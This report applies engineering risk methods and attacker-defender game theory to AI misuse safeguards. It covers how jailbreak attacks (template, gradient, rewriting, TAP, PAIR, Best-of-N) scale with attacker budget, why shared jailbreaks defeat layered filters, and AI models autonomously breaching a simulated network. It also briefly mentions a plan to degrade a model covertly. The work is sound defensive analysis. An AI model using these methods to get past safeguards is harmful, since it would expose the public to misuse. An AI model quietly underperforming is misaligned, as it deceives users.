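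Attack frequency is easier to estimate for common attackers. A large developer may see hundreds of clumsy attempts a year by people who know little about its defences. It can count them, forecast next year's number and check the forecast, much as engineers do with ordinary storms. It can't do this for a state intelligence service that attacks once and is never noticed. A single method for estimating attack frequency is therefore unlikely to suit every type of attacker.

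### Data that would narrow the dispute

A developer could estimate *d*, the share of attempts it detects, by having testers run 100 realistic campaigns from ordinary accounts without warning the staff who look for misuse. If the staff caught 30, the 95% confidence interval for *d* would be about 22% to 40%. Forty detected attempts would then imply roughly 100 to 180 real ones, a much narrower range than 50 to 400. The result would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers.

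Two organisations that look for attackers independently could also compare their lists to estimate the total number, including attackers neither has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. If a developer identified 40 criminal groups using its model, the police identified 30, and six were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. The true number would be higher if both mostly caught the same careless groups. The method would also require developers and police to share information about suspects, which privacy law might limit.

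Developers could learn about people who have not yet tried an attack by recording how attempts change when conditions change. For example, Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filter in August 2026. Comparing the number of suspicious biology campaigns before and after would give some idea of how many people the stricter filter had discouraged. The company would have to use the same detection methods throughout, or it could mistake a change in its monitoring for a change in attackers.

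Expert forecasts would also help. Several groups of experts could predict how many serious attempts of each kind developers would detect in the next year, and an outside body could publish the scores. If the forecasts did no better than repeating last year's figures, Brown and Cox's doubts about expert judgement would look justified for AI misuse as well. If they did much better, developers would have reason to use them for common attackers, though good scores on common attackers would be little evidence that forecasts of rare ones are accurate.

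## What changes when attackers respond to the defence

Engineers can compare building designs under the same wind load because the wind does not change according to where each design is weakest. An attacker can study or try a safeguard to find its weakest point before deciding where to attack. The attack therefore depends on the safeguard's design, and a calculation that treats it as fixed, like a wind load, can give the wrong answer.

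### Two routes into one model

Suppose people can reach a model through its website or its programming interface. Ten people a year try to misuse it, five by each route. Each attempt has a 0.02 chance of a breach through the website and a 0.10 chance through the programming interface. The developer should expect 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.6 breaches a year.

The developer then adds a filter that cuts the chance of a breach through the programming interface to 0.01. If the developer assumes attackers are still split evenly, the expected number of breaches is 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. But attackers who notice the filter will all use the website, so the expected number is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If they had always chosen the weaker route, the expected number before the change would have been 10 × 0.10 = 1.0.

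| | Attackers split evenly | All attackers choose the weaker route |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new filter | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| After the new filter | 0.15 | 0.2 |

In general, if λ attackers a year divide themselves among routes in fixed shares *w*, and *p* is the chance of success on each route, then

breaches per year = λ × Σ*wp*

If every attacker picks the best route, the average gives way to a maximum:

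breaches per year = λ × max(*p*)

A developer with a target of no more than 0.18 breaches a year would conclude from the average that it had met its target, but attackers who changed route would cause more breaches than that.

Bier, Cox and Azaiez warn in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* (2009) that analysts who add a security measure to their model but leave the threat unchanged will generally overestimate how much the measure helps. They suggest that if every American post office had publicly installed equipment to sterilise anthrax, attackers might have sent the anthrax by private courier instead.

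The size of the error depends on the next-best route. In the example, attackers who had always chosen the weaker route would achieve 0.8 fewer breaches a year, a larger drop than the 0.45 that the developer calculated. But if both routes had started at 0.10, a new filter that lowered one to 0.01 would seem to cut breaches from 1.0 to 0.55 a year, while attackers who switched to the other route would still achieve 1.0.

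Real attackers probably include both strategic ones, who respond to the defences, and ones who don't. Shan and Zhuang (2013) model a government that doesn't know which kind it faces. If half the attackers in the first example choose the best route and the other half split evenly across the routes, the developer should expect 0.8 breaches a year before the change and 0.175 after it.

### Attackers who move to another model

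The website and the programming interface belong to the same developer, so its records would show attackers moving between them. Attackers who switch to another company's model disappear from those records, which can make a safeguard look more effective than it is.

In a chapter of the same book, Guikema reviews research suggesting that when governments make one kind of attack harder, terrorists switch to another, for example from hijackings to assassinations. Some of this work also suggests that vigorous national campaigns can push terrorists towards more spectacular attacks, so a defender can't assume that attackers will move to something less harmful.

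Suppose ten attackers a year want help from a very capable model. Each has a 10% chance of jailbreaking it, and a success does one unit of damage. They would have a 20% chance with a weaker rival model, but a success there does only 0.3 units. Attackers choose the capable model because an attempt on it does 0.10 units of damage on average, compared with 0.06 for the rival. Together they do an average of one unit a year. If the capable model's developer cuts the chance of a jailbreak to 1%, all ten will switch to the rival and do an average of 0.6 units. Total damage then falls by only 40%, even though the developer's own model is no longer breached.

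Whether the safeguard worked depends on what the developer is responsible for. If the developer had never released its model, attackers would have done the same 0.6 units of damage with the rival's model. The safeguard has therefore removed all the damage that the release added, and Clymer and colleagues measure this added damage. But a government that wants total damage below 0.6 must get the rival to improve its safeguards too. The wide gaps between models on FAR.AI's leaderboard give attackers a reason to try several.

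### Attackers who give up

A safeguard may deter some attackers from trying at all. A calculation with a fixed number of attempts will then overstate the remaining risk.

Someone who wants money has a reason to attack only if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the gain and *C* the cost of trying, including the risk of arrest. For a $50,000 ransom and $1,000 of work, the attempt is worthwhile only if *p* is above 2%. A filter that cuts *p* from 10% to 1% would make this person stop, so it would prevent all of their breaches and not just nine-tenths of them. If each attempt cost $5, however, the break-even chance would be 0.01%, and the same filter would deter nobody. Identity checks and account bans may therefore deter more people than a slightly better filter, because they make each attempt more expensive.

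Deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks success is. In another chapter of the book on game theory, Azaiez models a defender who can discourage an attack by making success unlikely or by making the attacker's estimate of that chance unreliable. A strong defence can also encourage attacks, because defeating it brings prestige. A company that advertises its model as impossible to jailbreak might attract people who want to be the first to do it.

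Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* treats the claim that terrorists are irrational as a key argument against relying on deterrence. That claim matters less for displacement, where attackers respond to a defence by switching methods. Someone determined to attack whatever the consequences may still choose the method carefully, so a stronger safeguard would change the method without reducing the number of attempts.

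### Attackers who learn from failure

Unlike a storm, an attacker can learn from failed attempts, because each refusal reveals something about the filter. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, and that chance doubles after each failure, to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 28%, compared with about 5% if the attacker learned nothing.

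Knowledge also builds up across attackers. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study slightly altered images that fool image-recognition systems. They describe an attacker's knowledge as a set of attack types that can grow but never shrink. Defenders can't prepare for every type. In an earlier evaluation Dai and colleagues cite, the best defence achieved only 3.3% robustness against the worst-case attack.

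They therefore propose judging a defence partly by how well it recovers, which they call adversarial resilience. A resilient defence has to meet four conditions:

- Its error rate under known attacks stays below a limit δ*k*.
- Its error rate under a new type of attack stays below a looser limit, δ*u*.
- Within a short time Δ*t* of the new attack appearing, the error rate is back below δ*k*.
- It stays accurate on ordinary images.

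A language model's developer could set similar limits for jailbreaks, and use the repair-time tests that Clymer and colleagues propose to estimate Δ*t*.

Developers can also slow attackers' learning by banning accounts early or giving less informative refusals. But harmless users then learn less too, as they would have under Anthropic's short-lived plan to make Claude less effective without telling the user.

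### When attackers share a success

Anyone who finds a jailbreak can publish it for others to use. Suppose 100 people try one after another, each with a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, the expected number of breaches is one. If the first to succeed tells the rest, and nobody fixes the flaw, every later attempt succeeds too, and the expected number rises to about 37.

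The chance of at least one breach is 63% in both cases, but sharing changes how many breaches follow the first. A developer would miss this difference if it reported only the chance of a breach, or if it multiplied the number of attackers by the success rate of testers who worked separately.

Sharing also weakens the argument for stacking safeguards. In the earlier example, each layer fails on 8% of attempts. If 1% of attempts use a published jailbreak that beats every layer, but each layer's overall failure rate is still 8%, testing the layers one at a time would give the same results as before.

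| Number of layers | Attempts that get through if failures are independent | Attempts that get through if 1% use a jailbreak that beats every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 156 | 1 in 67 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 97 |
| 4 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 100 |

The fourth layer stops more than nine-tenths of the remaining attacks if failures are independent, but almost none with the shared jailbreak, because nearly everything that has passed three layers will also pass the fourth. Attackers have a reason to look for such jailbreaks, so correlated failures don't arise only by chance. Testers can check for them by trying the attacks that got past one layer on the next. If 8% of all attacks beat the second layer, but 60% of the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the second, multiplying the two layers' overall failure rates would badly understate the share of attacks that get past both.

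### Games in which the defender moves first

Operations researchers can account for the attacker's choice with an attacker-defender game. The defender first decides what to protect, then the attacker sees the result and picks the most damaging attack. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. The defender predicts the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and chooses the defence for which that reply does the least harm.

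Gerald Brown, the co-author of the objections to terrorism probabilities discussed earlier, helped to develop these models at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, write the fullest version in three stages:

min over *w*, max over *x*, min over *y* of the cost of running the system

The defender chooses *w*, the parts to protect. The attacker, knowing *w*, chooses *x*, the parts to destroy. The operator then chooses *y*, the best way to run what is left. For an AI developer, *w* might be a set of filters, *x* a campaign of jailbreaks, and *y* the bans and repairs that follow.

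#### What the games need as input

An analyst using this method needs a list of the parts an attacker could hit, the damage from losing any combination of them, the cost of protecting each one, and the attacker's budget. The analyst doesn't estimate how likely each attack is. In one of Brown and colleagues' models, the budget is the number of squads that terrorists can send at once. Defenders rarely know this number, so the researchers advise them to solve the model for a range of budgets and apply common sense to the results.

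They did this for the part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve that lies in Louisiana, using public data. With no defence, an attacker who destroyed the network's two oil sources would cut output to zero. If the government protected a critical backbone of the network, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other parts to bring output below half. Protecting a zone 10 miles around each source would preserve three-quarters of the capacity however many attacks took place.

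An AI developer could use budgets in the same way to define its assumed adversary. It might hire testers to look for the best possible attack for $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The budgets could come from RAND's classes of attacker, while the choice of attack would follow the worst-case approach. The result would be a fragility curve that plots the success of the best attack found against the attacker's budget. The curve would still depend on how well the testers searched.

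#### Why fixing the worst attack first can waste money

In a test model of an electricity grid, the attacker could cut four power lines and the defender could protect eight. Brown and colleagues compared the cost of lost power under three defences.

| Defence | Cost of the attacker's best reply, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,000 |
| Protect the four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | $538,000 |
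| Protect the best eight lines overall | $421,000 |

Protecting all four lines that the attacker would originally have cut costs 28% more than the best plan, which protects only two of the four. The attacker no longer cuts the other two, because they were most valuable to cut in combination with lines that are now protected.

AI developers often fix the worst jailbreak that a red team has found and then look for the next. The grid example suggests that developers who do this can spend their budget on weaknesses that a different improvement would have made less important. The analogy is limited, because the lines in a grid are all known, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways to jailbreak a model.

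Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, also considers measures that protect every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence work. For an AI developer, the equivalents might be account bans and monitoring across all its products. Such measures matter more as a defence improves. Once the website and the programming interface are equally hard to break, strengthening only one does nothing against attackers who can switch to the other. A measure that halves the chance of success on both will still halve the number of breaches.

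#### Hiding the defence

The games usually assume that the attacker can see the defence, which is prudent because an attacker who knows less can do no more harm. But secrecy can sometimes help the defender a great deal. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, someone crossing illegally had a 4% chance of being caught. Two visible checkpoints, along with a visible observation post, patrols, sensors and helicopter, raised this to 11%. A hidden field of sensors and two surprise roadblocks on the preferred route raised it to 60%. Brown and colleagues put little trust in the absolute figures but found the comparison plausible. They add that people would eventually learn about the hidden defences.

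A defender can keep some of the advantage by choosing at random what to protect. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives exact formulas for the probability of protecting each asset when the attacker knows these probabilities but not which assets will be guarded on a given day. A developer could similarly announce that people will review some share of suspicious conversations without revealing which ones. The defender has to supply the rewards and costs for both sides, and the formulas give valid probabilities only when these numbers meet certain conditions.

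A defender who moves first can also give information away. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines the case where the defender knows which site is weakest and the attacker does not. Spending more on that site reduces the damage from an attack there, but may also reveal to the attacker that the site is weak. Similarly, when an AI developer suddenly adds a strict filter on one subject, jailbreakers may guess that the developer's model is dangerous in that area.

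#### What the games leave uncertain

Bier and colleagues prefer these models to a fixed probability of attack, but list several reasons for caution. Game theory can assume that attackers calculate far better than real people do, or that each side knows what the other wants. It has had limited success in predicting what people do in experiments on bargaining and other standard games. Players can learn good strategies by trial and error, but this helps little when an attack takes years to plan and the attacker can try it only once.

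Planning for the attacker's best reply also keeps a developer from wrongly assuming that attackers are foolish, but it can lead the developer to spend heavily on defending against an attack that nobody wants to make. The games also assume that someone will attack, so they don't provide an estimate of how many attempts to expect, which a developer with a target risk needs.

### How structural engineers design for deliberate attack

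Structural engineers face the same difficulty when they design an embassy or a military headquarters. They either choose a bomb for the building to withstand, or assume that part of the building is already gone and check whether the rest stays up. They don't try to estimate how large a bomb to expect once every 700 years on average.

#### Choosing a bomb

The US Department of Defense's antiterrorism standard for its buildings long used specified weights of explosive to set how far a building had to stand from places where someone could leave a bomb. The 2007 version of *UFC 4-010-01* linked the largest vehicle bomb at the controlled perimeter to a quantity that guards would probably find in a search. The assumed bomb size therefore depended on another part of the defence. If the guards stopped searching vehicles, or bombers found a better way to hide explosives, the required distance might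 no longer be enough.

The Department of Defense kept secret the explosive weights its buildings were designed to withstand. *UFC 4-010-01* explained that an attacker who knew what every building could withstand might be able to exploit that knowledge, presumably by using a larger bomb. New York City can publish the wind speed its buildings are designed for because doing so doesn't affect how strong storms are.

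The US Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-01* (2018) removed the measures tied to a particular weight of explosive and set minimum measures that don't depend on an identified threat. Its introduction says the change will probably make many buildings cheaper. Slides from the US Navy's engineering command, NAVFAC (2024), describe the new rules as eliminating fixed distances while keeping minimum requirements for windows and doors. The department thus moved from assuming a specified attacker towards setting a common minimum, and AI developers have the same two options.

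#### Removing a column

Before the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, few American engineers checked what would happen if a building lost a column. According to NIST's *New Building Standard Paves the Way for Collapse-Resistant Structures*, the bomb destroyed three columns of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building, and nearly half the building then collapsed. The collapse, rather than the blast, killed most of the 168 victims, according to the Department of Defense's *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009).

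That standard, last amended in 2024, applies to the department's new buildings of three or more storeys. The engineer removes a column or a section of load-bearing wall from a model of the building and checks whether the remaining structure can carry the load around the gap. The engineer then puts the missing piece back and repeats the check with another. The check is the same whether a bomb, a lorry or a gas explosion destroyed the column. Marchand, Stevens and colleagues (2006), in *UFC 4-023-03*, call such rules "threat independent". If officials have identified a particular bomb threat, the engineer designs for it separately, and the building must still pass the collapse rules.

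The department doesn't estimate how often columns will disappear. It says there are too few past collapses to assess the probability of any particular cause, so the "risk assessment reduces to a consideration of consequences". It bases the requirements mainly on risk categories like those engineers use for wind.

| Risk category | What the building needs |
|---|---|
| II | Either the removed-column check, or ties that hold the floors together plus some stronger outer columns and walls |
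| III | The removed-column check and stronger outer columns and walls |
| IV | The removed-column check, ties, and stronger outer columns and walls |

Civilian engineers argued for years about whether they needed a national standard of this kind. The first, ASCE's *Standard for Mitigation of Disproportionate Collapse Potential in Buildings and Other Structures* (2023), covers both the method that assumes a specific threat and the one that doesn't. According to NIST, how much initial damage a building must survive depends on its size, occupancy and use. The standard is voluntary unless local authorities adopt it.

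An AI developer could run a similar test by assuming that one safeguard has already failed. For example, it could switch off the model's refusal training, or give testers a jailbreak that beats the input filter, and then measure whether the other layers stop them. The developer wouldn't need to estimate how often attackers get past the missing layer. The test would also reveal some of the correlated failures that testing each layer separately would miss. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the developer might have to show that its defences still held after two layers had failed.

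The test and the building rules share a weakness, because both require someone to choose how much damage to assume. *The Weakness of Robustness* (2021) describes the basis for the existing rules as quite weak, with relatively little research on how well the measures work or whether they are worth their cost. Engineers who don't consider how likely the damage is have no obvious way to decide whether the test should remove one column or three.

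#### What an informed attacker can do

Removing columns one at a time also doesn't show what an attacker could do by choosing several. *Influence of Attacker's Prior Knowledge on the Performance of Redundant Systems* (Iannacone and Cao, 2025) simulates a structure in which ten parts share a load. Five are brittle and break suddenly, and five are ductile, so they stretch and keep carrying load after they reach their limit. An uninformed attacker destroys parts at random, while an informed one destroys only ductile parts. The table shows the chance that the structure collapses once a later load has begun to damage what remains, calculated from the paper's robustness index.

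| Parts the attacker destroys | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 86% |

Without an attack, the chance is about 0.5%. Knowledge makes little difference to the chance for an attacker who can destroy one part, but raises it by about 20 percentage points for one who can destroy three or four. A test with a small attack budget may therefore understate the value of secrecy against a stronger attacker.

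Even so, an uninformed attacker who destroys one more part than an informed attacker always does better. In this structure, a defender would gain more by making each part harder to destroy than by hiding which parts matter. That conclusion may not apply to AI safeguards, because the simulation used a single idealised structure and assumed that informed attackers could destroy ductile parts as easily as any others. If one layer of an AI system stops most attacks, knowing which one could help an attacker more than several extra attempts.

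### Which parts of the engineering method still apply

A target risk still makes sense when attackers adapt, because it is the amount of harm people will accept, whatever the cause. Consequence classes still make sense too, and the Department of Defense relies on them for building collapse because it can't estimate how often attacks will happen.

Fragility testing can also be used when attackers respond to the defence, but it needs more care. A laboratory can break 20 similar beams and average the results, but a red team that averages 20 attacks will understate the danger if attackers can find out which one works best. Testers therefore have to report the best attack found at each budget as well as the average, and repeat the test when attackers learn something new.

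Engineers settle the distribution of loads before they design a building, but this step fails when attackers respond to the defence. A developer may estimate that organised groups attack its model once every five years, though that estimate depends on the safeguards and rival models of the period it came from. A stricter filter could send those groups elsewhere, and better safeguards on a rival model could bring them back. Either would change the return period, even if the attackers were the same.

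People who copy a trick from a forum and give up when it fails respond little to the defence, at least until someone posts a better trick. A developer can roughly estimate how much other attackers' responses matter by calculating its expected breaches a year twice, once with attackers in their present proportions and once with all of them on the weakest route. For the strengthened programming interface, the results were 0.15 and 0.2, so a developer with a target of 0.25 would meet it either way. When both routes started with a 0.10 chance of success per attacker and the developer strengthened only one, the results were 0.55 and 1.0. Reducing the chance on the other route to 0.01 as well would bring both results down to 0.1, provided that ten people a year still tried and none of them shared a jailbreak.

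## What effort in a test says about effort in the world

Any estimate of breaches per year depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds, and developers get that number from tests. A red team might report, for example, that it found no universal jailbreak in 100 hours. To use that result, a developer has to estimate how long attackers with different skills, tools and worries would need, and how soon that estimate will be out of date.

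### Why 100 hours has no fixed meaning

Suppose a skilled tester needs 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and is equally likely to find one in any hour. The chance of finding at least one in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/1000)

A 100-hour test then has about a 10% chance of finding anything. But if 1,000 equally skilled people each tried for two hours, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded.

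Many short attempts are rarely equivalent to one long attempt with the same total hours. AISI's expert needed over seven hours to break the stronger of the two systems it compared, and people who each gave up after two hours might never have broken it, however many of them tried. A 100-hour test could mean one expert working for two and a half weeks or 50 volunteers working for two hours each, and the two would test different things.

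Testers also have both advantages and disadvantages compared with real attackers. A professional red-teamer is probably better at jailbreaking than most criminals, and the developer may have explained how the defences work. But testers can't buy stolen accounts, and they may know less about the harmful subject. Testers looking for new jailbreaks also have to find them on their own, while an attacker can wait for someone to share one on a forum. A result from the same 100 hours of testing may therefore overstate the danger from a lone amateur and understate the danger from a criminal forum.

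Account bans can also make a real attack harder than a test. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of producing a jailbreak and a 5% chance of triggering a ban. A tester whose account stays open will eventually succeed. An attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or one in six, so the attacker will use six accounts on average. Six accounts cost $120 at $20 each, but $3,000 if identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $500, even if the filter stays the same.

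### How success grows with the attack budget

A single success rate can even rank two models in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, model A has a 5% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt, while model B always answers a fifth of harmful requests and never answers the rest.

| Attempts allowed per request | Requests that succeed on Model A | Requests that succeed on Model B |
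|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% |

Model A looks safer when testers allow one attempt, and much worse when they allow 100. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting a budget curve, which plots the success rate against the attacker's budget. They still have to choose a unit for the budget, and two studies from 2026 chose different ones.

#### Equal computing power

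*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model takes roughly 2*NL* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *L* is the length of the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The total includes operations for the target model, any AI model that helped the attacker, and the AI judge that decided whether an attack had worked. The paper then calculates how much computing an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests.

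The experiments tested three attacks on small open-weight models, with 200 harmful requests, up to ten queries per request, and ten repetitions of the whole procedure. The template attack puts the request into a prewritten prompt that disguises it. The rewriting attack uses a second AI model to revise the request after each refusal. The gradient attack uses the target's weights to search for text that makes a refusal less likely, and has to check 128 candidates at every step. The table gives the computation needed, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

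| Target model | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Never reached half (36%) |
| The same Qwen3 model with extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

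The gradient attack took 20 times as much effort on the larger Qwen2.5 model, but the template attack took less than three times as much. A developer who ran only the gradient attack would greatly overestimate how much protection the extra size gave.

Extra safety training helped against the rewriting attack but made the gradient attack much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used harmful requests in ordinary language, while the gradient attack finds strings that nobody would write. The training also protected some subjects better than others. With the template attack, reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much computing on harassment as on cybercrime.

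An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights can run the gradient attack on an open model and try the resulting text on the target. When the researchers did this, the success rate levelled off at 15% of requests, so more computation would not have helped much.

These relative costs can sound more reassuring than they are. The gradient attack took at most about ten hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or three minutes each. If the chip rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most about five cents, and even a twentyfold increase from a much lower cost would deter almost nobody. The study also did not cover frontier models or attacks adapted to a particular defence.

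#### Equal numbers of queries

Someone attacking a hosted model is more likely to run out of accounts than computing power. For this reason, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts queries to the target. Outsiders can count queries exactly, but can only guess how much computing a closed model uses. Repeated harmful queries also put the attacker at risk of a ban, which a count of computing operations doesn't reflect.

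Their measure, ASR@*B*, is the share of requests for which at least one of the first *B* queries succeeds. They compared 11 attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 queries for each of 200 requests. The table shows results for five of the attacks, averaged across the models.

| Attack | How it works | Requests that succeed | Average queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | A second AI model rewrites the request before sending it | 98.7% | 3.9 |
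| CodeAttack | Eight fixed templates | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | Random variations of the request | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | A second AI model searches through many rewrites | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | A second AI model revises the request after each refusal | 60.8% | 47.8 |

The ranking of the attacks changed with the number of queries allowed. On the smallest Llama model, TAP beat Best-of-N after five queries, by 60.5% to 43.5%, but Best-of-N was ahead after 100, by 96.0% to 91.5%. A developer that bans accounts after a few suspicious messages should therefore focus more on TAP than one that lets people keep trying.

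ReNeLLM needs few queries because it does most of its work beforehand on the attacker's own AI model, so the developer sees about four messages and none of the preparation. He et al. combined ideas from several attacks into a new one that needed less preparation. The new attack succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries, with about seven calls to the attacker's model per request.

Both studies measure success on individual requests, which is easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. The better unit of effort depends on what the attacker will run out of first. For a customer of a hosted service, that is probably queries. A thief with a copy of the weights can send unlimited queries, so computing power matters more.

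### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers test models on thousands of queries, but customers may send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behavior at that larger scale from test results, with the extreme-value statistics that engineers use for storms.

A query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer if someone sends it 10,000 times, because a model's answers vary. The researchers therefore estimated each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They converted *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then took the ten highest scores in the test and fitted a straight line:

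ψ(*n*) = α + β ln *n*

Here ψ(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, and α and β come from the test data. An engineer who fits a Gumbel distribution to each year's highest wind speed gets a similar line, with wind speed in place of the score and the return period in place of *n*.

In the invented example below, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest. The first two probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. On the fitted line, it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

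| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 test queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. Yet according to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

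To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested the queries on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

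Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful answer, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained the key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

A tenfold error is large, but a developer may be able to tolerate it when deciding whether a failure is likely to appear at all. But the largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and forecasting for a popular model would require extrapolating much further.

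The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same pool as the test queries. That may be roughly true of ordinary customers, but an adaptive attacker may need only 100 well-chosen queries to find a weakness that 100,000 random ones would miss. A newly published jailbreak would also break the assumption, because it adds a type of query that the test pool didn't contain. Jones and colleagues excluded adaptive attackers from their misuse experiments and list them as a problem for later work. A developer could still use the method to estimate the danger from people who copy known tricks, and use a red team to assess the danger from skilled attackers separately.

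### What expert hours measure

AISI reported that an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one system and over seven hours in a stronger one. Bounty testers spent more than 1,000 hours combined on Claude Fable 5 without finding one. That total isn't comparable to the time an expert needed to succeed, so Fable was not necessarily over 100 times as hard to break as AISI's stronger system.

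If every hour of the bounty testing were equally likely to produce a jailbreak, the rule of three would put the average time to break Fable at more than 330 hours, with 95% confidence. But if the bounty hunters worked for five hours each, none spent as long as AISI's expert did.

OpenAI has reported progress as a refusal rate rather than in hours of expert effort. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by a factor of almost five. Nobody can convert that improvement into hours without knowing how long an expert would need to find an attack outside the set.

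Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Inventing such a technique takes skilled researchers a long time, but someone who has a program that implements it mainly needs queries and computing power. If an expert needed 100 hours to break a developer's safeguards before the program existed, the developer can't assume that breaking them would still take 100 hours.

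A report of expert hours would be more useful if it also gave the number of testers, the longest time any of them spent, what they knew about the defences, which tools they had, and whether the developer banned their accounts.

### Breaking into a network for $168

AI has also greatly reduced the effort required for some of the attacker's other work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test in which AI models had to take over part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had planted a way into its earlier networks but not into Zero Energy, which also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the network.

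| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models received a goal and no further human help. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

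Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
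- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company. Other conditions may have made the result too low, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have helped the models.

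Supporting software alone can make a large difference to how well a model attacks. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 AI models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that organises a model's work, then closed the gap. A developer that had assumed attackers would need the best model would have had to revise that assumption even though no new model had appeared.

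Capability test results, like jailbreak test results, depend on the budget. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed both the difficulty of tasks AI agents could solve and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving. Stopping a model early may therefore make an attack look impossible when it only requires more computing power.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite.

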